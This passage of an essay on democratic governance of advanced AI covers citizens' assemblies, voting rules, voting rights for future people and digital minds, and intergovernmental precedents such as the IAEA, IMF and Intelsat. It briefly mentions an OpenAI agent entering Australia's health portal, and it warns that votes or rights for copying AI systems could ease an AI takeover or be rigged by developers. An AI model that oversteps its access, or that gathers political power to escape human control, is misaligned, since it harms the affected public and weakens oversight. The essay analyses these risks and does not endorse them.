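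Landemore now wants a much larger process, in three stages. Within months, AI models would consult people around the world, through platforms such as ChatGPT and Gemini, on what AI should do and never do. People would then test and revise the resulting draft in online discussions with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. If time ran short, the world would at least have the early draft.

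She concedes that the models are not neutral. *The Economist* compared 25 of them with the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and found that the values of many were more extreme than those of the average respondent in the survey's 88 countries. Some were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. She suggests having several models argue with one another and leave a record, but admits that a few companies would still control them all.

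She also argues that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this instead of discarding the constitutions. This is a fair defence of an imperfect draft about values, but it does little to justify letting an unrepresentative consultation approve a release, because later generations could not take back the model. A consultation run by AI companies would also fail the test that Landemore and Tang set a month later, since a rival government would have no reason to trust it.

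### Letting a model draft the options

A consultation with thousands of written answers needs a way to reduce them to a few statements that people can vote on. Generative social choice uses a language model to do this and places conditions on the result. Suppose 100 participants have written their views and the organisers want five statements that represent them. The model drafts a statement that it predicts a group of 20 people will strongly support, and the procedure assigns those 20 to it. The model then drafts a statement for 20 of the remaining 80, and the process repeats until everyone has a statement.

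Suppose the model always finds the best available statement and predicts people's ratings correctly. Then, if any 20 people would all strongly support the same missing statement, the procedure guarantees that at least one of them is assigned a statement they support that strongly. Ordinary approval voting does not guarantee this. If 60 of the 100 participants agreed with one another on everything, their five favourite statements could take all five places.

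The guarantee depends on how accurately the model predicts ratings, so participants should rate the final statements themselves. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, summarises Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels's criticism of simulations that replace real participation with a computed version of what citizens would say. A model that predicts ratings partly does this, and it would be least reliable for people whose views are rare in its training data.

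Even with five statements that represent everyone, the body would also need one of the earlier voting rules to choose among them. One statement might be for a ban, two for different kinds of restricted release, one for a delay and one for full publication.

### Can a mixed group outperform experts?

Some advocates of assemblies go further and claim that ordinary people can reach better answers than specialists because they think differently from one another. Landemore hopes that later stages of her consultation would add people with a wider range of perspectives, who could catch what a narrower group would miss. The best-known formal argument for the claim is a theorem that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004.

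Hong and Page consider a problem with a finite list of solutions, each with a score $V(x)$ on which everyone agrees. Solver $i$ starts from a solution $x$ and improves it as far as she can, reaching $\phi_i(x)$, where $V(\phi_i(x))\ge V(x)$. In a group, the members take turns until nobody can improve the solution. Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution alone, that one type of solver does better on average than all the others, and that for every solution short of the best, somebody in the population can improve it. If the population and the group are large enough, a randomly chosen group will then almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best individual solvers.

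Suppose a group is equally likely to start from any of four safeguard plans, numbered 1 to 4 by score. A security engineer can only turn plan 1 or plan 2 into plan 3, and a nurse can only turn plan 3 into plan 4. The engineer's average result is 3.25 and the nurse's is 2.75. Two engineers working together still average 3.25, because neither can improve plan 3, but an engineer and a nurse working together always reach plan 4.

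The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is trivial once its assumptions are spelled out. Under those assumptions, if the population is large enough, the best individual solvers are all copies of one person, while a large enough random group wins because it contains every kind of skill. This does not imply that a real assembly of 100 will outperform a team of specialists, who differ from one another and can recruit someone with the missing skill. If one person in a hundred knew what the nurse knows, a random assembly of 100 would lack that knowledge 37% of the time.

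Thompson's criticism of the theorem seems right, but the nurse example is still partly persuasive. A team of engineers may not know that it needs a nurse, and a varied assembly sometimes includes someone with a skill that nobody thought to look for. The argument also requires everyone to recognise an improvement when they see it. That is plausible when members are designing safeguards, where a flaw is often obvious once somebody points it out, but much less so when they disagree about how much risk to accept, because they then have no common standard for what counts as an improvement.

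### Are lay members too poorly informed?

In the summer of 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA, the technique of inserting genes from one species into another. The city asked a board of residents to decide. The members, who were not chosen by lot, included a public health nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. According to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026), they listened to evidence for months and then allowed the research under safeguards much like those leading scientists had proposed the year before at a conference in Asilomar, California.

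This suggests that lay people can learn enough about a difficult technology to reach a sensible verdict. But the scientists' proposals were already available, so the residents may have understood them well or simply trusted the people who wrote them. Observer also attributes the later growth of the city's biotechnology industry to clear local rules. The rules may have helped, but the industry had other reasons to settle near Harvard and MIT.

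There is better evidence that discussion changes opinions. In 2019, organisers brought more than 500 registered American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major political issues, and surveyed both them and a control group. The participants' policy views moved a long way towards those of the other party's supporters, and their hostility to the other party fell. The control group makes it unlikely that national events explain the change. The new opinions were not necessarily more accurate, because a one-sided briefing would also bring people's views closer together.

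In theory, an assembly could answer a factual question reliably even if each member were only slightly better than chance. If 101 members were each right 55% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 84% of the time. But they would all have heard the same witnesses, so one misleading presentation could sway most of them at once, just as a shared test report can mislead a panel of experts. Members might also consult persuasive AI systems between meetings. It would be safer to have experts judge the test results and ask the assembly what risks people should have to accept.

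Rose's *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. An assembly that appeared to overrule such experts on a technical matter could therefore lose public confidence.

An assembly could also do some of its work before a crisis. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* proposes that members set limits on what officials may do in an emergency and later review whether the officials kept to them. An assembly that takes months to reach a verdict could decide in advance who may shut down a system and for how long, even though it would be too slow to decide on an urgent shutdown itself.

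### What happens to the recommendations

Most citizens' assemblies can only make recommendations. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) observes that most experiments in deliberation have remained small and rarely changed what institutions do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the preoccupation with temporary assemblies and calls for research on lasting democratic publics instead. The objection matters here because the companies affected by an assembly's advice still have lobbyists after the assembly disbands.

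France's climate convention, whose 150 members were drawn by lot, made 149 proposals in 2020. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which advocates government by lot, claims that France implemented over 60% of them. But the members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. The two figures may be compatible, since a government can weaken a proposal and still count it as implemented.

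A promise to hold a referendum gives an assembly more influence, but the voting rule can still block its proposal. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens recommended a new electoral system in 2004. Nearly 58% of voters supported it in a referendum the following year, but it failed because the provincial government had required 60%. In Ireland, an assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and about two thirds of voters approved the change in 2018. In 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments based on a later assembly's work, although the government had changed the wording.

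Landemore compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke although no court can enforce it. She does not expect the constitution to bind anyone as a treaty would. States and companies that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to computer chips. That threat is weakest against the countries and companies that matter most, because they already control much of the research and many of the chips.

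Government contracts could put more immediate pressure on companies. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes an American council of 100 people chosen by lot, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by companies, research groups and members of the public with at least 100,000 signatures. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test how models trained on each one behaved. Only companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three.

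Frazier leaves much of the design open, and the choice of voting rule could defeat the design's purpose. Under a proportional rule for three places, any group of more than a quarter of the council can secure one. If 26 members favoured a very permissive constitution, it would take one of the places, and every company could choose it over the two stricter ones. The council could prevent this by requiring each constitution to win the approval of at least 51 members.

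## Who is entitled to a vote

Whoever sets up an assembly, panel or board must first decide whom to include. Frazier's council would consist only of Americans, although people elsewhere would use the resulting models and bear some of the risk.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) lists three questions that face anyone who wants AI to follow society's combined ethical views. The first is standing, or whose views count, which in a governing body means who is entitled to a vote. The second is measurement, or how to find out what those views are. The third is aggregation, or how to combine them, which is the job of the voting rule.

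How a body measures people's views can matter as much as its voting rule. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that asked her how people ought to drive would save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses, in which the rates ranged from −6% to infinity. If these are yearly rates, then at the lowest rate a harm 50 years away counts 22 times as much as the same harm today, and at the highest it counts for nothing. A body that asked the public about long-term risks could get very different answers depending on how it asked.

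### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Suppose ten states set up a governing body and vote 6–4 against admitting eight others. If all eighteen had voted, and the eight had all favoured their own admission, the proposal would have passed 12–6. Each result is convincing only to someone who already accepts the electorate that produced it. The ten could first vote on which electorate should decide, but that vote would need an electorate too.

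Baum's example is women's suffrage, which in the United States and other countries began with men voting for it. If the men had voted no, excluding women would have been just as unfair.

Designers also cannot leave the question to an AI system, because they would first have to specify whose views it should consult. Gabriel (2020) makes a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* about systems that learn values from examples. Somebody still has to choose whose behaviour the system learns from, and whether to leave out people who behave very badly. Founders therefore need a principle that does not rest on a vote, and democratic theory offers two main candidates.

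### Everyone affected, or everyone bound

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, while the all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone the decision binds. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's health portal affected Australians, but the American rules on testing such agents did not bind them. Only the all-affected principle would have given Australians a say in those rules.

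The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the all-affected principle, taken seriously, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Who a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which nobody knows beforehand. For example, releasing a system affects anyone it might harm, while withholding it affects patients who would have benefited from it. The electorate has to be set before the vote, so it must include everyone whom any possible result could affect.

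Suppose a country of 50 million people is deciding whether to license a system that carries a small risk of worldwide catastrophe. Under the all-affected principle, all eight billion people should have a vote. Under the all-subjected principle, only the 50 million should, because the licence changes nobody else's legal duties. If an international body made the decision instead, a ban on running the system would bind people in every member state, so the all-subjected principle would give all of them a vote.

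In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (edited by Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin argues that the all-subjected principle is also broader than its supporters expect. He notes that states apply some criminal laws to foreigners abroad, such as laws against counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. Under the principle, a country that made it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to copy a model's weights would owe everyone in the world a vote on that law.

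### Is a world electorate workable?

In the same collection, the political theorist Mark Warren defends the all-affected principle against three objections. One is that when billions of people vote, each vote is worth almost nothing, and that people so far apart lack the ties that self-government needs. Warren replies that separate bodies could handle separate issues, and that people can also exert influence through lawsuits, public argument and advocacy groups. For AI, this could mean letting foreigners submit evidence before a release and sue for damages afterwards. These rights would help protect people against fraud or a data breach, but nobody could sue after a catastrophe.

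The philosopher Robert Nozick raises another objection. If several people want to marry a woman who loves somebody else, her choice affects them all deeply, but they have no right to vote on it. Warren answers that the principle covers only essential interests, meaning people's chances to develop their abilities and govern their own lives, and that it cannot justify overriding someone else's essential interests. A rival company would therefore not be entitled to a vote just because a release would reduce its sales.

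Warren similarly answers the third objection, that a world electorate is too large to be feasible, by arguing that most effects are too minor to justify a vote. This answer works for many decisions, but it hardly shrinks the electorate for a system that might kill people everywhere, since no interest is more essential than survival.

Equal votes can also produce bad results when people have unequal stakes. Suppose the release would give each of the 50 million residents a benefit of 10 and each of eight billion foreigners an expected harm of 0.01. The total benefit is 500 million and the total harm is 80 million, but with equal votes the foreigners would defeat the release by 160 to 1. If votes were proportional to stakes, the release would pass with 86% of the vote. If the harm to each foreigner were 0.1 instead, it would get 38% of the weighted vote and fail.

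In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare ways of weighting votes by stake. Besides strict proportionality, they discuss giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions, much like the credits in quadratic voting. An equal total would not help someone who had more at stake than others in every release.

Weighting votes by stakes would require somebody to measure the stakes, and Goodin warns that people would exaggerate theirs if asked. Warren adds that the public would see unequal votes as a ranking of citizens. Goodin prefers one vote each because he thinks a person with little at stake in one decision will have more at stake in another. He concedes that stakes may not even out this way in a body with a narrow purpose, such as a school board. A body that dealt only with superintelligence would also have a fairly narrow purpose. Equal votes are easy to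 defend there if the main danger is a catastrophe that threatens everyone alike, but harder if it is unemployment in a few countries.

Goodin proposes a higher tier of government, with limited powers, that represents everyone whom decisions affect or bind across borders. Local matters would stay with local voters. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) accepts that an ideal world would have no limit on who could vote, but holds that there should still be limits on what they vote about. For example, a world tier might decide whether to release a system with worldwide risks and leave each country to decide whether its schools use it.

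A world election would partly answer Kratsios's complaint about accountability, because voters could remove their representatives. But it would need the cooperation of governments that do not hold free elections at home. If those governments appointed the representatives instead, their citizens would effectively have no vote.

### Children and people not yet born

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, according to Baum. He thinks excluding them may do little harm if their parents can vote, because parents care a lot about their children. Even so, the exclusion can change a result. For example, a population of 100 might have 25 children, 30 parents and 45 other adults. If the parents oppose a release 18–12 and the other adults favour it 27–18, it passes 39–36. If parents also cast votes for their children, and those votes split as the parents' own do, the release fails 51–49.

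Proxy votes for children rely on parents to vote in their children's interests. But a parent with a serious illness might reasonably want a risky medical system released at once, while her healthy child would be better off waiting for more tests.

People who do not exist yet have no parents to vote for them. At about 130 million births a year, more people will be born in the next 65 years than are alive now, and Baum notes that the Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years. Baum argues that a process that gives future generations no standing at the start will probably neglect them.

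In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that excluding distant generations does not violate the all-affected principle, because we cannot affect them. A common argument for this view is that large decisions change which people meet and have children. Somebody born in 2300 would probably never have existed if we had decided differently, so she can hardly complain that our decision left her worse off. But on this view, a release that ended human life would also wrong no future person, because no future people would exist. This implication seems a better reason to doubt that the principle is complete than to ignore the future.

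A trustee can speak for future people, with or without a vote. The trustee might have the right to see test results, question the developer and delay a release. But future people can never correct or dismiss the trustee, so much depends on who appoints them.

Reserved seats give votes to trustees who represent future people. If two trustees join a nine-member body that decides by simple majority, a release needs six of eleven votes. Trustees who opposed every release would have the same effect as raising the threshold for the original nine from five votes to six. The trustees contribute more than that only if they judge each case on its merits and sometimes vote yes because future people would benefit.

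A higher threshold for irreversible acts can protect later generations without trustees. Suppose the nine judges in the earlier example consider an unsafe release 50 times as bad as a wrongful delay when they count only the living, and 500 times as bad when they include later generations. Including later generations then raises the best threshold from six votes to seven. The case for a higher threshold is strongest for publishing a model's weights, because publication settles the matter before people who are now ten years old can vote, while a decision to hold the system leaves it open for them. A high threshold still harms future people if it blocks something that would have made their lives much better.

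### AI systems as voters

Both principles could in theory give votes to AI systems. According to *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenberg, 2022), the conventional view is that an AI qualifies if and only if a political unit's decisions affect or bind it in relevant ways. To be affected, an AI seems to need interests, and so perhaps the capacity to feel or want something. It might be bound without having any interests, because that seems to require only the ability to understand and follow rules.

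*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI called Emma, whose mind is much like an ordinary adult's. She is subject to laws and company rules but cannot vote or own property, and her developer does not let her form political views in case they annoy customers. If Emma has a mind like ours, it is hard to find a principle that gives every human adult a vote but denies her one.

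Giving every digital mind (a mind that runs on a computer) a vote creates a problem if these minds can copy themselves. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that they could multiply until they formed an enormous majority, which would control taxation and property law under ordinary democratic principles. An election could be decided by who could afford to make the most "voting-clones".

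Suppose 100 human voters are deciding on a release, with 60 against and 40 in favor. One of the 40 makes 30 digital copies of her own mind, and each copy gets a vote and agrees with her. The release now passes 70–60, although nobody has changed their mind. Even 21 copies would have been enough. A two-thirds requirement would have raised that number to 80, which might cost her more but would not stop her. Her opponents could make copies too, and the result would then depend on who had more computers.

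| Rule | Result after the copying | What it assumes about the copies |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | Passes 70–60 | Each has full moral status, and that entitles it to an equal vote |
| One vote per lineage | Fails 60–40 | They may have full moral status, but it does not entitle each to an equal vote |
| At most ten copies per person | Fails 60–50 | Each is a full person with a vote, but nobody has an unlimited right to create such persons |
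| No vote for digital minds | Fails 60–40 | They lack the necessary status, or protecting humans justifies excluding them |

A lineage is an original mind with all its copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies, so here each of the 31 minds would have 1/31 of a vote. That removes the political incentive to make copies. But copies can lead separate lives and come to disagree. If 20 of them later turned against the release, their combined votes would count for less than one human neighbour's vote.

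Limiting the political power of copies because of how they were made looks like discrimination by birth. Shulman and Bostrom themselves propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), they reply that equal status does not always require equal treatment. If somebody mass-produced copies illegally, the law might limit those copies' political power to discourage others from doing the same. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, though an individual copy would be penalised for something its creator did.

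Lineages may also be hard to count. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that if a system can copy itself and merge with its copies or with other systems, there may be no clear answer to how many persons it contains. A company could get around the rule by training thousands of slightly different minds that all favoured its products. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat everything one company made as a single lineage.

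Limits on copying would let the body keep one vote per mind. They could be quotas, or a bond that covers the needs of each new mind. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by arguing that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, any society with a welfare system would soon restrict the practice. But a limit for each person is not enough to protect a vote. If three members of the minority made ten copies each, the release would again pass 70–60, so the body would need to cap the total number of copies. It would also have to monitor privately owned computers, probably in every country. A contributor to the forum thread *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world* objects that one vote per copy would severely restrict the creation of legal copies, which many people would want for reasons unrelated to politics.

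Denying digital minds the vote is by far the simplest rule to apply. It is easy to justify if they have no conscious experience or interests, and much harder if they do. Baum likens excluding AIs merely because they would outvote humans to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority. He also cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who would avoid the problem by never building AIs that deserve standing. That would mean giving up any benefits that only such AIs could bring, and developers would have to recognise in advance which AIs would deserve standing.

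Shulman and Bostrom consider whether humans could claim a special privilege, much as states favour their own citizens over needier foreigners. They warn that people once used similar arguments to justify racial oppression. Favouring humans on the basis of social ties would not exclude every AI, because people may be closer to an AI they work with daily than to a stranger on another continent.

A body could protect AI systems without giving them votes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests there is a case for rights against interference, such as rights to own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital minds more legitimate power. That danger is especially acute for votes in the body that decides whether to restrict AI systems. As long as nobody can reliably tell whether a system has interests, or whether its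 developer designed it to vote a certain way, a governing body would be wise to give AI systems no vote and to appoint a human trustee for their welfare.

Humans would also decide when to reconsider. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that ten years after the first digital mind, 60% of citizens would believe that such minds exist, but only 30% would support giving them civil rights beyond basic protection from harm. A referendum then would probably restrict the vote to humans, whether or not digital minds deserved it.

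## How intergovernmental organisations vote

In existing intergovernmental organisations, the voters are states. Founders have mostly chosen one of three voting rules: unanimity, majority voting with one vote per state and no vetoes, or weighted voting. Under weighted voting, some states have more votes than others, usually because they contribute more money or use the organisation's services more.

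Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, explain the choice of voting rule by a trade-off much like the one Buchanan and Tullock described for individuals. A stricter rule makes decisions harder to reach but reduces the losses that a majority can impose on the states it outvotes.

Suppose two states would each gain 10 from a release and a third would lose 5. A majority vote approves it, for a net gain of 15. Under unanimity, the third state blocks it unless the others pay it at least 5. Now suppose the two states would each gain only 2 and the third would lose 10. A majority vote still approves the release, for a net loss of 6, but under unanimity the third state can block it. If a state expects to be in the third state's position often, it has good reason not to join a body that decides by majority.

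Posner and Sykes find all the existing systems unsatisfactory, and they blame this more on the intellectual difficulty of designing a good one than on great-power politics. They think quadratic voting could solve the problem in theory. But a well-designed rule would need the consent of states that could do better without it, and getting that consent has been a large obstacle in practice.

### What founders have chosen

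Blake and Payton compiled the founding rules of 266 organisations created between 1944 and 2005 in *Balancing design objectives* (2015). Roughly 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought. The majority group includes organisations that require a supermajority, if members have equal votes and no vetoes. Blake and Payton recorded only the rule each organisation's main body used for ordinary business.

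Large organisations rarely choose unanimity. In Blake and Payton's model, an organisation that has no major power among its founders and does not deal with security or economics has about a 50% chance of choosing unanimity with five founders, 25% with fifteen and almost zero with more than forty. A focus on security raises that chance by 48 percentage points. Banks and funds, which need particular states to provide the money, are 76 percentage points more likely to use weighted voting. A governing body for superintelligence would deal with security, which points to unanimity; it might have many members, which points to majority voting; and it would badly need a few particular states, which points to weighted voting.

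The figures also leave out every proposed organisation whose founders failed to agree. They are evidence of which rules states will accept, but they don't measure how good the resulting decisions are.

Many organisations seldom vote formally and treat a proposal as agreed if nobody objects. Blake and Payton argue that the written rule still matters because members bargain knowing who would win a vote. NATO, for example, requires consensus, which let Turkey block the alliance's operational planning for Libya in 2011. Turkey did so partly to restrain France, which wanted a coalition outside NATO to keep political control. The veto applied only to NATO's own actions. In a survey of about 1,000 delegates that Forethought summarises, organisations with consensus rules received lower ratings for their ability to solve problems, though these ratings were delegates' impressions, not measured results.

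The table compares five bodies by who can block an important decision if every member votes yes or no.

| Body and decision | Votes needed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, enforcement measure | Nine of 15, including all five permanent members | One permanent member, or any seven members |
| IAEA Board, finding that a state broke its obligations | Simple majority of 35 | Any 18 members |
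| IMF, change in members' quotas | 85% of weighted votes | The United States alone |
| Seabed Authority's Council, matter of substance | Two thirds of 36, with no chamber's majority opposed | Three members of a four-member chamber, or any 13 members |
| Intelsat in 1964, important decision | The US vote plus 12.5% of all votes | The United States alone, or the European members together |

### The Security Council's vetoes

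Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine votes for any Security Council decision. On non-procedural matters, the nine must include all five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), although in practice an abstention by one of them does not block the decision. The Charter obliges a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, as *Questioning Unlimited Veto Use in the Face of Atrocity Crimes* (2020) notes. That duty does not extend to enforcement, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. If a body governing superintelligence adopted the same rule, a member with a veto could block any penalty for an unauthorised release by an AI company based in its country.

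The great powers would not accept a UN Charter without the veto. During the 1945 negotiations, an American delegate warned the other states that removing the veto would leave them with no Charter, and tore up his copy of the draft. The veto lets one permanent member of the Security Council block a resolution that almost every other member supports. E-International Relations' *The Veto* recounts that in 2014, thirteen of the fifteen members backed a resolution urging countries not to recognise the referendum in Crimea, while China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

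A high voting threshold guards against approving dangerous technology better than vetoes do. Suppose fifteen members judge a system independently, and each approves a safe one 80% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, as in the earlier nine-member example. The Council's rule would approve 33% of safe systems and 0.09% of unsafe ones. Requiring eleven of the fifteen votes, with no vetoes, would approve 84% of safe systems and 0.07% of unsafe ones. The reason to grant vetoes is therefore to persuade powerful states to join.

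### Majority votes at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Norway's prime minister offered as a comparison for an AI institution, gives no state a veto. Every member state has one vote in its General Conference. A 35-member Board supervises most of the agency's work. The outgoing Board designates 13 members for their advanced nuclear technology, and the Conference elects the other 22.

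The General Conference and the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency decide most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, so abstentions do not count. Both need a two-thirds majority to approve the budget. The Conference also needs two thirds to approve amendments to the Agency's statute or to suspend a member.

The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency can find, by simple majority, that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, the rules meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either could have vetoed the same text in the Security Council.

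The Board has few penalties of its own. It can cut off the Agency's technical assistance and report the state to the Security Council, where the permanent members can again use their vetoes. Powerful states probably accept majority voting on the facts partly because they still control the consequences. Forethought describes a similar bargain over the UN General Assembly, where powerful states expected to lose votes and made sure its resolutions would not bind them.

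An AI body on this model could determine that a system was unsafe even if its developer's home country objected. The finding would be useful, but it would not by itself stop the system's release.

### Votes in proportion to money at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund lends to countries in financial difficulty. Every member has the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5% of the total. The rest depend on members' quotas, their financial stakes in the Fund, which broadly reflect the size of their economies. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and no other member has as much as 7%.

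Most ordinary decisions at the International Monetary Fund, including loans, need only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States cannot block a loan alone. A change in quotas needs 85% of all votes, and an amendment to the Fund's charter needs that share plus the support of three fifths of the members. Any state with more than 15% of the votes can therefore block either change, which gives the United States a veto that the charter does not mention.

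The United States can also use its veto at the International Monetary Fund to block changes to the quotas that give it that veto. In 2010 the Fund's governors approved larger quotas for emerging economies, but the reform did not take effect until January 2016, after the US Congress had consented. A body that weighted votes by each country's current share of the AI industry could find it similarly hard to change the weights once another country caught up.

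When the founders of the International Monetary Fund met at Bretton Woods in 1944, weaker states feared that weighted voting would leave them exposed to later changes of policy, according to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*. A right to leave offers some protection, because the threat of departure makes stronger members more careful. But a state that left an AI body might regain the freedom to release any AI system it liked, and the remaining members would bear some of the risk.

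Some evidence suggests that weaker states were right to worry about weighted voting. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) concludes that when contributions bring voting power, large economies can steer resources towards their preferred partners. It finds no sign of this in more democratic institutions such as the UN.

### Separate chambers for the seabed

The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. It uses a form of concurrent majority, a requirement for separate majorities in two or more groups. Its 36-member Council has three chambers of four members each, one for large consumers of the minerals, one for large exporters and one for large investors in seabed mining. The developing states that hold most of the remaining seats form a fourth chamber.

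The Council needs two thirds of the votes to make a substantive decision, and a majority of any chamber can block it. Forethought describes the rule as requiring a majority in every chamber, which slightly overstates the requirement, because a 2–2 tie in a chamber does not block a decision. The Council needs consensus to decide how to share the financial benefits.

The 1994 agreement that created the chambers reverses the default for mining applications. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. Two members of a four-member chamber can therefore save a plan that the other 34 oppose. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan goes ahead.

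This arrangement protects companies from political obstruction. Applied to AI, it would let two states with large AI industries force through a release that experts had recommended, even if every other state thought the risk unacceptable. A body that copied the chambers would do better to make non-release the default.

The agreement reserved a seat for the United States among the large consumers, where it could block a decision with the support of two of the other three members. The United States still has not joined. Forethought suggests that it held out for weighted voting, but Posner and Sykes, quoted in *Lit review of some international organisations*, call the refusal puzzling. They suggest that Washington might have wanted to avoid sharing revenue, or that it could wait for better terms because seabed mining was not yet profitable.

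Domestic politics explains the US absence at least as well as the voting rule does. The US government signed the 1994 agreement, but the full Senate has never voted on joining the underlying treaty. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters without going through the Authority. Near-veto power in an organisation may be worth little to a state that thinks it can do what it wants without joining.

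### Intelsat's sixty-day rule

The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their expected use of the system, estimated mainly from international telephone traffic. The founding agreements gave the United States 61% of the votes. New members could together receive no more than 17%, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives a starting share of 60.1% and a minimum of 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent, because 83% of 60.1% is about 49.9%.

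The members tried to decide unanimously and usually did. If they failed, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American vote plus another 12.5% of all votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so even with their support the United States needed at least one European partner. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share required fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with the support of those three allies alone.

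The European veto was thus temporary, while the American veto was permanent. Posner and Sykes's trade-off may explain why both sides would accept this. The Europeans had time to bargain, and the United States knew that bargaining could not delay a launch indefinitely.

A similar rule might suit a dispute about whether a system needs more tests, because the smaller states could delay its release while independent evaluators ran them. But if the threshold fell automatically at the end of the period, the state that wanted the release could simply wait. The body could instead lower the threshold only after the tests were complete.

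The United States could have built Intelsat's satellites alone. It accepted limits because a joint system would win it goodwill in the Cold War, and because it needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. The arrangement was also temporary, and a permanent agreement later capped the American share at 40%. Forethought nevertheless presents the early Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build AGI.

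### The Baruch Plan

Governments came closest in 1946 to putting a dangerous new technology under one authority. That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the US plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage the potentially dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

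Most of this came from an earlier State Department report. Baruch added that punishment for violators must be certain, and that no permanent member could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The veto would have remained for other matters.

The Soviet Union refused. It wanted atomic weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed first, and it wanted to keep the veto. In December 1946 the Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the Commission's proposals in the Security Council in June 1948.

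The dispute over the veto was substantive, because giving it up would have affected the United States and the Soviet Union very unequally, even though the same rule would have applied to both. The Security Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes to pass a decision. The United States could usually get those votes with the support of friendly members, while the Soviet Union could count on only one or two votes besides its own.

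Even so, the veto probably does not explain most of the failure. In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that the veto would not apply to the daily work of the control bodies, and the two sides still could not agree. Moscow objected to foreign ownership and inspection of its industry. It also objected that the United States would keep its bombs while other countries opened their mines and factories. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

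The clause would also have done little to strengthen the plan, because punishing either great power for building bombs would have meant something close to war, whatever the voting rule. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the earlier report, thought the demand for punishment was a mistake. It gave the Soviet Union a good public reason to reject a plan it would probably have rejected anyway.

A treaty on superintelligence would face the same sequencing problem. If China had to admit inspectors to its data centres before American companies gave up any of their lead, it could object much as Moscow did, even with a veto. Founders would probably have to agree on simultaneous steps before the voting rule became the main obstacle.

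### Where the comparisons fail

Most of these organisations had more time than an AI body might. The IAEA dates from 1957, but Forethought notes that it took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968, when states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Intelsat was faster. Its founders signed their first agreement two years after Congress passed the satellite law, and the system covered the globe five years later. A delay of 60 days mattered little to a project that took years, but it could matter a great deal to an AI company whose rivals might release a better model in the meantime.

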